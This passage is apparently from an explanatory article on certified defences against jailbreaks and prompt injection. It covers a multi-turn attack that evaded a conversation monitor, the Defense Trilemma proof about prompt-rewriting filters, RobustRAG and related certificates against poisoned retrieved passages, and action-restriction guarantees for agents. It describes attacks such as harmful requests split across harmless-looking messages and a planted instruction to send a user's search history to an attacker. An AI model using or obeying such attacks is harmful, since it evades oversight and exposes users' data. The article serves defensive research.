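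Pratap and colleagues also spread harmful requests over four messages that each looked harmless. These attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, while a monitor checked the conversation after every message. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack, complied 75.7% of the time. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms didn't help find attacks. The researchers had to supply their own rule for when the monitor should raise an alarm, and another rule might work better. Still, a budget for a single prompt doesn't describe an attacker who spreads a request over several messages.

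### What the Defense Trilemma proves

The audit covers only six defences, so a better one might still exist. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a general limit on programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) measure how unsafe the model's response to a prompt x is, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. If D(x) is the rewritten prompt, no D can have all three of these properties:

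- *Continuity.* Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- *Utility preservation.* D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- *Completeness.* f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that it has no gaps. The proof has three steps:

1. Since there are no gaps, the safe region has an edge. Some prompt z has f(z) = τ exactly, with safe prompts as close to it as one likes.
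2. D leaves all those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave z unchanged.
3. Then f(D(z)) = τ, which is not below τ, so D is not complete.

For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ is 0.5. A continuous program that leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged. If the program instead turns every number from 0.5 upwards into 0, it is complete but not continuous, because its output jumps at 0.5.

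Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory with the proof checker Lean, so its conclusions follow from its assumptions. The weak point is how well those assumptions describe text, because prompts are sequences of separate tokens with nothing between one sequence and the next. The researchers show that the theorem fails without connectedness, using a space of two separate prompts. To apply the theorem to language models, they extend the scores of real prompts to a continuous space that contains those prompts. But the point z may then lie between real prompts, in which case an attacker couldn't type it.

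The theorem also allows z to be harmless, because its score is exactly at the threshold and a cautious developer can set the threshold at a level where responses are still acceptable. A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay clearly unsafe, but only if f rises faster near the edge than the rewriting can lower it.

In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that theorem predicted that three points on a map of prompts would stay unsafe, and all three did. The researchers had designed the rewriting for this test to move prompts almost sideways, so it was unlikely to make them safe. A different program, which was not continuous because it could jump up to eight steps across the map, left no unsafe points.

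Bhatt and colleagues also proved a version for finite sets, which needs no assumption about gaps. If D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must map two different prompts to the same one. For any unsafe prompt u, D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. D therefore maps both u and D(u) to D(u), and these two prompts differ because only one of them is safe.

This result is much weaker than the continuous one, because it shows only that a complete defence has to discard information, not that one is impossible. Discarding information is often the purpose of a defence. For example, a program that replaces every harmful request with "Please explain that you can't help" discards what the request said. Anyone who wants a record of attacks therefore has to save the requests before the program rewrites them.

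The theorems don't cover additional safety training, checks on the model's output, human review or filters that reject prompts, such as erase-and-check. The main obstacle for real filters is recognising every harmful prompt, which is a different problem from continuity.

### Tasks where the guarantees still hold

A certificate for a safety filter remains valid when the filter protects a chat model, but it covers only the filter's decision. The whole system is safe only if the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the attack stays within the budget, and the model responds safely to everything the filter lets through. Chen and colleagues say their own certificates don't establish the safety of an entire deployed system.

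The guarantees also carry over when a chat model works as a classifier. Suppose a company uses one to sort customer emails into billing, technical and other questions. The company writes the instruction and the customer writes the email, so the defender can delete words from the email and leave the instruction intact. There are only three labels, and the proof for CERT-ED holds for any classifier, including a chat model. The main drawback is still that each text requires thousands of runs.

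Another kind of certificate covers ordinary variation in prompts. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes that keep a prompt's meaning shift a model's internal outputs in a systematic direction, and that correcting for this shift increases the share of examples with a certificate. This kind of certificate suits careless typing better than deliberate attacks. The paper leaves long answers to future work.

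Text from third parties is a more promising case, because the attacker may face a real limit, such as a website's cap on comment length. But even a 500-character comment holds roughly 80 English words, far more than the certified radii for emails and news items. A defender who knows where each comment begins and ends can instead limit the number of malicious comments and allow each to contain any text.

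### Certificates for retrieved documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The attacker's budget is a fixed maximum number of retrieved passages. The attacker can write anything in those passages and is assumed to know the whole defence. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question from each group alone, so a malicious passage can corrupt only one of the answers.

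The system then has to combine answers that may use different words. One method counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the frequent keywords and asks the model for a final answer based on them, without the passages. Suppose seven of ten answers to a question about the highest mountain mention "Everest", and a keyword needs at least three mentions to be kept. One malicious passage can reduce the count for "Everest" to six and give "Fuji" one mention, so only "Everest" is kept.

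The other method averages the groups' predictions for each next token. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so with ten groups, one corrupted group can change a token's average probability by at most 0.1. If the leading token is ahead by more than 0.2, the attacker can't change which token is chosen.

The guarantee does not require the same wording every time. If M(r, a) scores how well a response r matches a reference answer a, the certificate is a number t such that

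M(r, a) ≥ t for every response r that the attacker could cause.

For factual questions, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could certify 38%. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. In tests with real attacks, including planted instructions, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

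This setting avoids most of the earlier problems. The user's question stays the same, so a malicious passage shouldn't change the right answer. The certificate covers the answer's quality rather than its exact tokens, and the model sees the complete question with whole passages. The remaining weak point is the budget, because the tests mostly assume one malicious passage among ten, and no method can work if malicious passages outnumber the useful ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker will rarely control most of the top results of a trusted search engine, but that seems less certain for obscure questions that few websites discuss.

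Researchers disagree about whether to trust a document's rank in the search results. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on it, because attackers can manipulate it. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that seem more reliable, which should help if attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results but may hurt if they succeed. Its guarantees hold with high probability.

RobustRAG also has to run the model several times per question. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid this by combining the passages before the model reads them. Their method forms every possible subset of a given size and chooses one that is close to more than half of the others, as measured by their embeddings. This works only if most subsets contain no poisoned passage. With K passages, e of them poisoned, and subsets of size n, the condition is

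C(K − e, n) > ½ × C(K, n).

With ten passages in pairs, two poisoned passages leave 28 clean pairs out of 45, which is enough. Three leave 21, which is not.

With a fifth of the passages poisoned, the method answered 71% of one set of questions correctly, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. But the proof limits only how far the combined embedding can move. This doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct, because opposite statements can have nearly the same embedding. Tan and colleagues also designed the method to defend against false information and excluded prompt injection.

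### Guarantees that need no limit on the text

A vote over answers can come too late to prevent harm if the model can also take actions. Xiang and colleagues mention a planted instruction to send the user's search history to an attacker's website. If the model can open web addresses while it reads each group of passages, it may send the history before the vote begins.

One alternative is to limit what the text can cause instead of limiting the text. Let u be the user's request and s any text that someone else has written. A separate program works out a set A(u) of permitted actions from the request alone, before the model reads s, and blocks everything else. The guarantee is then

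every action taken belongs to A(u), for every text s.

The guarantee holds for planted text of any length and wording, even if the model follows every instruction in it. For example, if the user asks for a summary of an email, the set of allowed actions A(u) might contain only "show text to the user". The model may still output a command to forward the email to a stranger, but the program won't run it. The proof depends on the program, which is ordinary software, and not on how the model responds to unusual text.

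This guarantee does not cover whether the summary is true. The email can still cause the model to leave out something important or show the user a false warning. The attacker can also misuse any permitted action. If the user asks the assistant to reply to the email, a planted instruction might get it to include private information, so the program would also have to restrict what the reply may contain.

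Some requests make A(u) hard to define. "Do whatever the email asks" gives the sender control on purpose, and "book the hotel Anna recommends" requires the assistant to take a name from her message. The program could ask the user to confirm each such action, but then safety depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. The method also does not protect against a user who asks for forbidden information, because the harm is then in the answer itself.
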